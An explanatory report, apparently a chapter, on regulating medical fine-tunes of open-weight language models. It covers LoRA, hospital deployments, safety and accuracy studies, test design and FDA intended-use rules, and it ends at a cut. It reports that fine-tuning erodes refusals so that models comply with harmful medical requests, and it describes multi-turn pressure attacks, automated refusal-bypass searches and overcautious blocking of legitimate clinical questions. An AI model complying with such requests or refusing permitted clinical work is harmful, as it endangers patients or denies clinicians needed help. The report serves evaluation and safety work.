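# Regulating fine-tuned open-weight models in medicine and other licensed professions

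## What a domain fine-tune is, and who takes part in making and using one

A domain fine-tune is a general-purpose language model trained further on material from one field, such as medicine, law or finance. Language models produce text by predicting what comes next, and training one from scratch takes an enormous amount of text and computing. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others publish some of their models as open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and change them. A start-up or a hospital department can train such a model a little more on clinical questions and answers, then offer it for questions that people normally take to a doctor.

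Most countries license the people who answer such questions for a living and regulate many of the products doctors rely on. Fine-tunes don't fit easily into either system. The company that trained the original model may not know of the company that adapted it, and perhaps neither knows who reads the answers.

### From open weights to a fine-tune

A language model's parameters, also called its weights, are billions of numbers. To produce a word, software turns the preceding text into numbers, combines them with the parameters in a long series of multiplications, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The parameters encode any ability the model has to work with anatomy or drug doses, as well as its tendency to decline certain requests.

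Customers of a hosted model such as ChatGPT send their questions to the company's servers, and the parameters stay there. The developer of an open-weight model releases the parameters as a file, usually without the training data. Whoever downloads the file can run and alter the model without knowing what text it was trained on.

Fine-tuning restarts the training process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In medicine an example might be a question paired with an answer that a clinician has approved. The model assigns a probability to each token of the approved answer in turn, and the software measures the miss with a quantity called the loss:

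L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the question and the tokens before t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sum runs over all of them. The loss is zero if the model gives the approved answer a probability of 1, and it grows as the model gives those tokens lower probability. The software uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, changes each one slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch.

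In a hypothetical case, a company downloads a base model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company collects 100,000 question-answer pairs of about 1,000 tokens each and trains the model on the full set three times. The fine-tuning therefore covers 300 million tokens, or 1/50,000 of the original training total. A network of clinics then deploys the fine-tuned model. At first only its doctors use it. They type in a clinical question, read the answer and decide what to do for the patient (use A). Later the network lets patients question the same model directly, with its parameters unchanged and no clinician reading the answers first (use B).

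The company would probably not adjust all 8 billion parameters. The usual shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and puts two thin matrices beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the model can use

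W′ = W + BA

in place of W. Training touches only the 131,072 numbers in A and B, less than 1 percent of the matrix. B starts out as all zeros, which means that fine-tuning begins from exactly the base model's behaviour. The cost of the shortcut is that BA can express only a restricted kind of change (its rank is at most 16, where an unrestricted update could have rank 4,096).

Afterwards the company can distribute A and B as a small separate file, or add BA to W and publish a full-size model. In both cases, the word "frozen" is a little misleading because every answer depends on W + BA, even though W stays as the base developer left it. A small add-on can change the model's behavior a good deal, including how readily it refuses a dangerous request.

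LoRA makes fine-tuning feasible for a small team. Ordinary training stores four numbers for every parameter it adjusts: the parameter, its gradient and two running averages that guide the next step. At four bytes each, that takes 128 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. With LoRA, the frozen parameters can be stored in compressed form at about half a byte each, or 4 gigabytes in all, and only the parameters in the add-on need all four numbers. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) reports that every set-up tested fitted on a 24-gigabyte consumer card. The small fine-tune matched a leading hosted model, but only on one narrow task, picking out entities in radiology reports.

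The examples may well cost more than the machine. A clinician who spent five minutes on each of 100,000 pairs would need more than 8,000 hours, or at least four years of full-time work. Developers are tempted to generate examples by computer, but the synthetic data gave worse results in the radiology study.

Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters at Lausanne University Hospital in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*. They left out fine-tuning because many health institutions lack the extra computing power it requires. Their own server had three ageing graphics cards. A firm that fine-tunes models for many clinics, like the company in the invented case, supplies the computing power they lack.

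### Why clinics want a model of their own

Privacy is the reason hospitals and researchers give most often. The Lausanne team could not send patient data to outside services. NAVER, the Korean internet company, built KMed-31B from an open-weight model so that institutions with limited hardware could run it on their own premises (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026). Bi, Ma and colleagues argue in *OpenMedEval* (2026) that local open models remove the privacy problem entirely.

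*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes running DeepSeek-R1, a large general-purpose model, inside University Hospital Bonn. This created a new store of sensitive chats, prompts and server logs. The data protection officer capped chat storage at 30 days, and the information security officer required a live audit. Privacy rules do not keep hosted models out of every hospital, however. For example, *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* evaluates a two-month pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise in a hospital's internal medicine division.

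The cost of using a model depends on its size and on how many questions staff ask. In *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter version costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a year, while the full 671-billion-parameter model costs 2 million yuan or more. A local model has no fee per question, so the case for it gets stronger as staff use it more.

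Control is another motive, and one regulators should welcome. The vendor of a hosted model can update or retire it, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it, so a test result from March still describes the model in use in October. Local language is the remaining motive. Lausanne's records are in French, and Jacaranda Health, a non-profit that answers pregnant women's questions by text message in Kenya, needs a model that handles Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi dialect that mixes Swahili and English.

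### The medical families

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) lists the main families of domain fine-tunes and the models they were built from.

| Family | Maker | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | Google | Gemma 3 |
| Meditron3 | EPFL, Lausanne | Llama 3.1 |
| OpenBioLLM | Saama | Llama 3 |
| Aloe | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 |
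| UltraMedical | Tsinghua University | Llama 3, Llama 3.1 |

According to Nakao and Takemoto, the makers of these models mainly wanted better performance on medical tasks and gave limited attention to safety. Whether the models perform better is disputed, since Bi and colleagues note that specialised models have not consistently outperformed general ones.

Golden and Pilgrim (2025), in *MedGemma*, presented Google's open health models as starting points for developers. Google's documentation page, *MedGemma*, lists patient interviewing, triage, clinical decision support and summarisation as possible uses. It leaves validation for each use to the developer and states that the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" for reading images. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* adds that Google has neither evaluated nor optimised that version for multi-turn applications. Patient chat is a multi-turn application,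 so a company that built use B on MedGemma 1.5 would do so without Google's evaluation or optimisation for that use.

Mohta and Golden (2026) announced MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, describing it as a model that developers can use to build clinical tools for servers or offline devices. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that Google built it from Gemma 4, that the smaller of its two sizes runs on a phone, and that Google expects clinicians to oversee and verify whatever developers build with it.

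### What is known about real use

According to Faisal, Google puts the MedGemma family at more than 10 million downloads since 2025, with over 1,000 derivative models. Download counts are weak evidence of use in patient care, because they also include downloads by students for personal projects and by automated scripts.

Hospitals have installed open-weight models. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals up to June 2025 and found 58 deployments of DeepSeek in 48 of them. The most common purpose was help with diagnosis, mentioned for 35 of the 58 deployments, while only 6 mentioned patient education. Hospitals reported testing the model before deployment in 21 cases but never explained how. This evidence comes from public announcements, so it is better evidence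 that a hospital installed a model than that its doctors use it.

The Bonn hospital's system is better documented. After a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists, the hospital made it a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees. The radiologists reported critical errors most often when the model drafted conclusions from findings, and none when it translated or simplified reports. In Japan, Hokkaido University Hospital has run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on its closed network since 14 September 2026, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

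These are general-purpose models, however, and most have far more than 8 billion parameters. Medical fine-tunes in routine care are much harder to find. The Lausanne team tested two Meditron3 models on real French records, but only as an experiment, and none of the models in it gave consistently satisfactory results on decision support. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* cites a survey in which 31.5 percent of US nonfederal acute care hospitals reported generative AI integrated with their record systems, but that figure covers both hosted and open models, so it does not show how many hospitals use medical fine-tunes.

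The clearest case is Jacaranda's text service, PROMPTS, which resembles use B. *Demo: Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* describes an earlier version, a fine-tune of Llama 3 called UlizaMama, which handled over 12,000 questions a day in Kenya. On MIT Solve's competition page, *PROMPTS*, Jacaranda says the service runs on an adapted Gemma model that answers common questions automatically and passes riskier ones to nurses. Faisal reports that Jacaranda has since fine-tuned MedGemma for Tanzania. The service has reached 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). The system flags about 7 percent of messages as possibly urgent, which would be around 1,000 a day, and sends them straight to a nurse. A team of 18 nurses monitors the service around the clock and audits answers.

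*How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) gives Jacaranda's figure for its total reach by 20 November 2026. The figure counts everyone the text service has ever reached, so it greatly overstates how many women have received an answer from a fine-tuned model.

Patient-facing services can also give the model a much smaller role. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Matsushita and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy. Its local model, which has 8 billion parameters, only makes small talk. The system answers clinical questions by quoting from a list of answers that clinicians have vetted.

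### The chain from developer to patient

Six parties stand between the original training run and the person with the symptom. In the invented case, the company is the fine-tuner and the clinic network is the deployer. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as Jacaranda does by fine-tuning a model and running the service.

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Its own training data and tests | Future versions and their terms of use |
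| Fine-tuner | The base parameters, its own examples and tests | The parameters, and what it says the product is for |
| Hosting site | Accounts, files, download counts | Who can fetch the files from its pages |
| Deployer | Questions, answers and logs on its own system | Instructions to the model, access, version, the off switch |
| Professional | The patient and the answer | Whether to act on the answer |
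| Patient | The answer | What to ask and disclose, and whether to seek a human |

The parties at the bottom of this table are the ones who notice a model's faults, but those nearer the top have the means to fix them. A clinic notices that the model gets paediatric doses wrong, but the fine-tuner has the training examples and the base developer has the original data. A downloaded model sends nothing back automatically, so the fine-tuner and base developer learn of the error only if someone tells them.

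The hosting site checks users less than it appears to. According to Google's *MedGemma model card*, a visitor who wants MedGemma from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, must log in and accept Google's terms, and the site processes the request immediately. Google gets a record of consent, but nobody reviews what the visitor plans to do with the model. MedGemma 1.5 is also available there under another user's account.

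For the same reason, nobody can recall released weights. If the base developer in the invented case found a dangerous flaw, it could take down its page and publish a corrected version, but the copy in the clinic network's server room would stay the same, as would every fine-tune that other people had made from the flawed model. Because the weights don't change, a hospital can trust last spring's test results, but any mistakes in the model also remain in use until each deployer acts.

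Product law, chiefly medical device regulation, determines whether the fine-tune needs approval from a regulator or an outside body before the clinics may use it. This depends largely on what its maker says it is for. AI law, above all the EU's AI Act, places duties on those who develop and deploy AI systems and models, and some of these duties depend on how much computing went into the training. Licensing law reserves certain work for qualified people. This matters most in use B, where there is no doctor between the model and the patient.

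## Testing what fine-tuning did to accuracy and safety

A base developer that publishes a chat model has usually tested whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The company in the invented case might want to rely on those tests, because it only wants to add medical answers. But fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that the model's refusals depend on, so the developer's results are for a different model from the one the clinics will use.

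### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers often publish an open model in two versions. The raw version only continues the text it receives. The developer makes the chat version, often labelled "Instruct", by training the raw version further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. A company building a question-answering product would normally start from the chat version and inherit its refusals.

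The company then trains the model on its 100,000 pairs, each a question followed directly by an answer. Unless the company adds examples of declining, nothing in the training rewards a refusal, and each step makes a direct answer a little more likely. Refusals can weaken quickly because they are often shallow. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reviews research that found safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. If a refusal depends on the model opening with words like "I can't help", long training on direct answers can undo it.

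Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless and unrelated to medicine. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on school maths problems, film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and computer code. The models then complied with more harmful requests than before. Mixing in harmful examples made the problem worse, but a company can't prevent it just by checking its training data for dangerous content.

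### How much safety fine-tunes lose

The most informative experiments give the same prompts to a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 high-risk medical queries, 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and dangerous drug interactions. A good response refuses the harmful detail and, where possible, directs the person to safe help. Another language model judged the responses, marking each one unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content and separately recording whether it gave concrete steps that someone could act on. Its judgments about unsafe content matched human labels 91 percent of the time on a sample of 200 queries.

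The 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe responses to 1.6 percent of the queries. UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of that model, gave them to 61.2 percent, and 47.5 percent of its responses contained steps someone could act on. Another medical fine-tune of the same model gave unsafe responses to only 4.8 percent. Medical content therefore can't be the whole cause, and Li and colleagues point to differences in how the developers trained their models. The company in the invented case starts from a model of the same size, and its model's rate of unsafe responses could fall anywhere in that range.

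Patients rarely stop at one question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, tested 22 models on 2,345 conversations in Japanese, each with three turns and each pressing harder towards a breach of the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The company Intelligent Internet built its II-Medical models from Qwen3, Alibaba's general-purpose family, and they scored lower at both sizes:

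| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 |

Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. A test of single questions would have missed most of that decline.

Three human annotators checked 327 of the replies, and the automated scores came within two points of theirs 76.5 percent of the time. A two-point error matters a great deal for a single reply, but over thousands of replies such errors should mostly cancel out, unless the judges consistently score the style of medical models too high or too low. Language doesn't explain the medical models' weakness either, because all six did even worse in English. But Liu and colleagues designed the conversations as attacks, and ordinary patients don't behave that way, so the scores measure how much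 pressure a model withstands rather than the share of patients who would receive a harmful answer.

Evidence from law and finance points the same way but is weaker. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,635 requests that would breach a professional code: 837 in medicine, 887 in law and 911 in finance. Three experts in the field all had to agree that a request was a violation before it was included. Each model received every request three times, and two language models scored the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall. Some of the worst scores came from specialised models, including DISC-LawLLM and Saul-7B-Instruct in law and FS-LLaMA in finance, which often complied when a request looked like an ordinary client's question.

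Hui and colleagues did not compare each specialised model with the model it was fine-tuned from. A legal model with 7 billion parameters differs from GPT-4o in size, age and safety training, so its bad score might have little to do with the legal fine-tuning. Small size alone does not explain the score, though, since a 12-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta trained specifically for safety came close to GPT-4o.

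Nakao and Takemoto did compare medical models with paired general-purpose models, but in a very different setting. They gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. The model could refuse or reply with a structured command for one of the robot's 11 skills. A judge model recorded a violation if the response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The average violation rate across all models was 54.4 percent. Of the 14 medical models in the paired comparison, seven had lower rates than their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models averaged 3.4 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

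### Why UltraMedical and Aloe get opposite results

That average hides movements in both directions, and some of them contradict the results on medical queries.

| Fine-tune | Unsafe responses found by Li and colleagues | Robot violations found by Nakao and Takemoto |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical, from Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2% (chat version 1.6%) | Fewer than its counterpart |
| Aloe, from Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9% (chat version 1.6%, raw version 59.7%) | More than its counterpart |
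| Aloe, from Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.6% (chat version 20.7%) | More than its counterpart |

Most of the confusion about Aloe comes from the choice of comparison. Li and colleagues present the Llama-based Aloe as the one model that fine-tuning made safer, with unsafe responses falling from 59.7 to 23.9 percent. The 59.7 percent is for the raw version of Llama that Aloe's makers started from, which had not been trained to refuse. They included safety examples in their training data, which evidently helped. But Aloe was still about 15 times as likely to give an unsafe response as Llama's chat version, which anyone can download for free. The Qwen-based Aloe ended up close to Qwen's chat version, which was already fairly unsafe. If the robot study also used chat versions for comparison, its results for Aloe fit this pattern reasonably well.

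The two studies' results for UltraMedical conflict, and differences in scoring probably don't explain why. Both studies counted even partial failures, and Nakao and Takemoto got almost the same results for the models when they repeated their analysis with a measure based on the severity of harm. Judging errors also can't explain the gap between 1.6 and 61.2 percent, since the judge agrees with people nine times in ten.

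The models' starting points explain more of the difference. On the medical queries, Llama's chat version refused nearly everything harmful, so fine-tuning could hardly improve its safety but could greatly weaken it. In the robot study, all 17 models in the Llama family broke the principles more than 60 percent of the time. Fine-tuning had little refusal left to remove, and even an accidental change could lower that rate.

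Prompts and output format explain why the same family had such different baselines. Many of the robot instructions, such as changing the settings on a device, resemble legitimate hospital orders. The robot also needs structured commands, and Nakao and Takemoto cite evidence that refusals learned in ordinary conversation are less reliable when a model has to answer in a fixed format. They read UltraMedical's result as a sign that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety. It could also mean that the fine-tune had become worse at operating the robot, since a garbled command may harm nobody. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Medmarks*, a comparison of 61 models on medical tasks, that medical fine-tunes were more likely to ignore formatting instructions. The robot study did test whether models refused harmless instructions, but it counted only explicit refusals, not garbled commands.

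Testing UltraMedical and Llama's chat version on both sets of prompts, with the same judge, would largely settle the question. Until then, the 61.2 percent figure should matter more to a clinic, because its doctors and patients will type questions and read text, as in the study by Li and colleagues.

### Getting the refusals back

The easiest fix is an instruction telling the model to behave responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto tried one on the 17 models with the highest violation rates, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. With the same instruction, the smaller MedGemma refused 96.3 percent of harmless orders, up from 7.0 percent.

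A separate filter can instead block dangerous questions before they reach the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, a small model that Meta trained for this purpose, blocked 98.6 percent of the harmful queries. It also blocked 74 of 1,000 ordinary clinical questions, or 64 according to the paper's appendix. The wrongly blocked questions included some about palliative care and sedation in intensive care, which doctors in use A would have good reason to ask.

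A different drawback in use B is that the filter also blocks safe, useful guidance. Li and colleagues also scored whether a response gave such guidance while withholding the dangerous part. Llama's chat version scored 96.2 out of 100 without the filter and 1.3 with it, because a blocked query gets only a refusal. Someone who has taken an overdose needs to be told to call an ambulance, so a patient service would have to send blocked messages to a nurse or answer them with an emergency notice written by clinicians.

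A third approach edits the fine-tuned model's parameters directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding about how models refuse. At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. The researchers run the original chat model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the numbers for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, r, is called the refusal direction. Shifting the model's numbers along r makes it more likely to refuse.

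Adding r to everything would make the model refuse harmless questions too. The method therefore looks for the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. Let W be one of the layer's matrices in the fine-tune, and let Π be the operation that keeps only that part of its output. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where α sets the strength. If the layer would have produced the output h, the edited layer produces

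h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The term in brackets is a single number that should be large when h looks like the output for a harmful prompt and close to zero otherwise, so the edit pushes the model towards refusal mainly on harmful prompts. Like LoRA, the edit adds a low-rank matrix to the original, but this matrix doesn't need to be trained.

They applied the edit to five fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Gemma 2, and measured the share of harmful requests in each model's own field that it failed to refuse:

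| Fine-tune | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

Scores on two medical question sets did not change. Refusals of harmless instructions rose by 0.2 points on average and by 1.3 at most. An older method that adds the refusal direction indiscriminately raised them by 94 points.

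These are good results for a repair that takes so little effort, but they don't amount to a safe medical product. The medical Llama still complied with about one in nine harmful medical requests. The legal Llama's failure rate fell only from 66 to 43 percent against an automated attack that searches for ways past a model's refusals. The finance Gemma lost five points on a general reading test. Chhabra and colleagues also had to tune the strength of the edit for each model, and their models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, are now well out of date. The edit produces a new set of parameters, so a company that uses it has to repeat all its accuracy and safety tests.

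Preventing the problem looks easier than repairing it. The company could include refusals and safe redirections among its 100,000 examples from the start. Aloe's training data included them too, but Aloe's 23.9 percent suggests that including some is not enough.

### Whether the fine-tune is more accurate

Some buyers might accept a loss of safety if the model became a much better doctor's assistant. Fine-tuning usually improves scores on exam questions. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), it raised the average score of Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model on medical question sets from 74.73 to 81.03 percent. Warner and colleagues tested six recent medical models on 30 benchmarks that also covered calculations, clinical notes and open-ended reasoning, and the models beat their general counterparts on nearly all of them. They excluded older medical models as badly outdated, so the result describes the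 best current fine-tunes. Five of the six models came from Google or the Chinese developer Baichuan, which have far more resources than a start-up.

The gains from fine-tuning are less reliable on tasks that resemble clinical work. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a benchmark meant to reflect real clinical records. Several fine-tunes that had gained on exam questions, including the smaller MedGemma, did worse on it than their base models. Among open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the best average score (0.436). The researchers suspect the cause is the training data, which comes mostly from exams or computer-generated text. The company in the invented case is also training on question-answer pairs, so this result may apply to its model.

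The effect of medical fine-tuning on accuracy also depends on model size. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared MedGemma with Gemma 3 at two sizes. At 4 billion parameters, MedGemma diagnosed better in most specialties, and its overall accuracy in nephrology was 0.241 higher. At 27 billion, its advantage was inconsistent and disappeared in nephrology, neurology and radiology. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tested how well models appraise scientific articles, found a statistically significant difference in only one pair, Qwen3-8B and its fine-tune II-Medical-8B. Fine-tuning seems to help most when the base model is small and knows little, so an 8-billion-parameter model could plausibly benefit, but it might not.

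Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, mostly beat medical fine-tunes by a wide margin. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent and the larger MedGemma 5.9 percent. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) also found frontier models ahead of every medical model it tested. In *MEDSYN* (2026), however, medical models averaged 64.10 percent on heart and lung cases, against 60.00 percent for hosted commercial models and 46.15 percent for general open models about ten times their size. The study covered eight specialties, so a narrow lead in one of them could be luck. All of these comparisons predate MedGemma 2.

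Which AI tool doctors prefer depends on whose questions the researchers use. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical search tool, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. An earlier study that took its questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT found the general models better. Neither result can safely be assumed to hold in a clinic with its own mix of patients and questions.

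A clinic can also improve a general model without fine-tuning it. *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) describes a way of steering general models while they run, which closed much of their gap to medical ones. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a commercial product that adds instructions and software for managing a consultation to language models. The company behind Doctorina ran the study, which used 150 synthetic consultations in Polish. Doctorina's first diagnosis was right in 82.0 percent of cases, against 57.0 percent for eight physicians. Kimi K3, a general model working without Doctorina's instructions and software, reached 78.7 percent, too small a difference to show that either system was better.

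For a hospital that can't send patient data outside, the realistic alternative to a fine-tuned model is a newer or larger general model that it can run on its own servers. A fine-tuner should have to show that its product is better than that model. The scores of hosted frontier models are irrelevant here because the hospital can't use them.

### When patients ask the questions

Most of the accuracy scores above come from models that received a complete, well-phrased problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model has to rely on a patient's description instead. Doctors wrote ten scenarios of the kind people face at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command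 R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group did significantly better than these users at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do.

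In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. Llama 3 mentioned a relevant condition in 67 percent of conversations, compared with 99.2 percent when it had the whole scenario. People then failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

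The company can't use benchmarks or simulated patients to predict how well real users will do with its model. Benchmark scores above 80 percent sometimes corresponded to success rates below 20 percent among real users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the people had, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. The three models tested are now old and none was fine-tuned for medicine, so a newer model that asks better questions might do better. But fine-tuning on single questions and answers, as in the invented case, doesn't teach a model to notice what a patient has left out.

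### A before-and-after test for the clinics' model

The company should first settle exactly what it is testing: the final parameters, the instructions that go with them, any filter, and the compression. Compression matters because Warner and colleagues found consistent losses when they stored each parameter in half a byte, and almost none when they used a full byte. A small company may well use the half-byte format to fit the model on cheap hardware.

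Three models should then answer the same prompts under the same settings: the fine-tune, the chat version it came from, and the best general open model that the clinics could run instead. The prompts should include:

- real questions from the clinics' doctors, with personal details removed and answers that clinicians have agreed on;
- harmful requests in every category that matters, since an average can hide a disaster (Grok 4.3 gave unsafe responses to 8.7 percent of the queries in the tests by Li and colleagues, but to 75.5 percent in one category);
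- harmless questions that sound alarming, to catch a model that has become useless through caution;
- for use B, conversations of at least three turns in which the patient leaves things out, changes the story or insists.

Because all three models see the same prompts, the company can use a paired test, which looks only at prompts where two models differ. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests produce 45 cases where only the fine-tune is unsafe and 15 where only the chat version is. McNemar's test, which the researchers behind *CareMedEval dataset* also used, gives

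(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

If the two models were equally safe, a test statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so the fine-tune is clearly worse here.

One run per prompt isn't enough. When Nkansah and colleagues ran the same 150 cases through Doctorina twice, the first diagnosis was right both times or wrong both times in only 128 of them. If a model answers a question dangerously one time in ten, a single run has a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and five runs have a 41 percent chance. The company should run each prompt at least five times, use the same randomness settings as the clinics, and count the prompt as a failure if any run fails.

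These tests produce too many answers for clinicians to read. An automated judge can grade them all, as long as clinicians review every answer it flags and a random sample of those it passes. Two clinicians should grade each of these answers without knowing which model wrote it, and a third should settle disagreements. Grades should record how badly an answer could hurt a patient as well as whether it is right.

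For use B, the company also needs to run a trial like the one by Bean and colleagues, in which real people without medical training use the model and a control group uses its usual sources of information.

Where to set the limits is a judgment, but some results should stop a release. For either use, these are:

- a clear rise in unsafe answers over the chat version, overall or in any one category;
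- an error that could kill a patient and that a busy doctor might miss, such as a tenfold overdose for a child;
- no improvement over the general models on the clinics' own questions, because then the clinics would be accepting the risks of fine-tuning for nothing.

Use B needs stricter limits because no doctor reads the answer first. The company should not release the model to patients if even one test conversation steers a person with an emergency away from urgent care, if the model's safety falls faster from turn to turn than the chat version's, or if people using it choose no better than the control group. The last condition would have ruled out all three models in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

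If a model handles 300 different emergency conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, because a model that fails 1 percent of the time has roughly a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. At that rate, a network whose patients send 1,000 emergency messages a year could have about ten failures. Testing more conversations and monitoring the model after release both reduce this uncertainty. The company should rerun the whole set of tests whenever it changes the parameters, the instructions, the filter or the compression.

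## Deciding whether US law treats the model as a medical device

A model that passes every test in a careful evaluation can still be illegal to market in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Congress defined a device by its purpose, as an instrument, machine or similar article, or a component of one, intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that FDA has authority only over software functions that meet this definition. The same 8-billion-parameter model could therefore be a device in one product and ordinary software in another.

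### How FDA works out what a product is for

FDA looks for "objective intent", so the company in the invented case can't settle the matter by announcing its intentions. The regulation *Meaning of intended uses* defines the term and is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. Evidence can come from labels, advertising, what staff say or write, the product's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. It can also come from the firm's knowledge that people use the product for something it never advertised.

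A line on the company's website about helping doctors reach a diagnosis would be enough to show that the model is intended for medical use. If the company wrote nothing, FDA could still point to the 100,000 clinical training examples, which are part of the model's design, and to the fact that the only customers are clinics.

Several warning letters show how FDA applies this to software. In *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), FDA told the maker of SeniorLife.AI that its product was a device because of its intended use. AGG's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, a law firm's bulletin, describes a letter about software marketed for exercise and rehabilitation. The maker had not mentioned diagnosis, but FDA thought the marketing implied that the software could predict falls or cognitive decline, which went beyond the purpose FDA had cleared. AGG's *There Must Be Some Misunderstanding* describes another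 maker that misjudged its software's category. FDA found that the product was a device without the necessary approval and called it "adulterated".

Under the regulation, FDA won't treat a firm as intending an unapproved use of its authorised device just because the firm knows that health care providers use it that way. This exception doesn't cover a model that FDA has never authorised.

Each party in the chain also has its own intent. A seller who intends a different use than its supplier did must label the product for the new use. The base developer may have published a general model, but the company gives it a medical purpose by adapting and marketing it. If the company sells it for doctors only (use A) and the clinic network later opens it to patients (use B), the new use reflects the network's intent, though the company would struggle to distance itself from that use if it knew and kept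 supplying updates.

### Weights posted for "research only"

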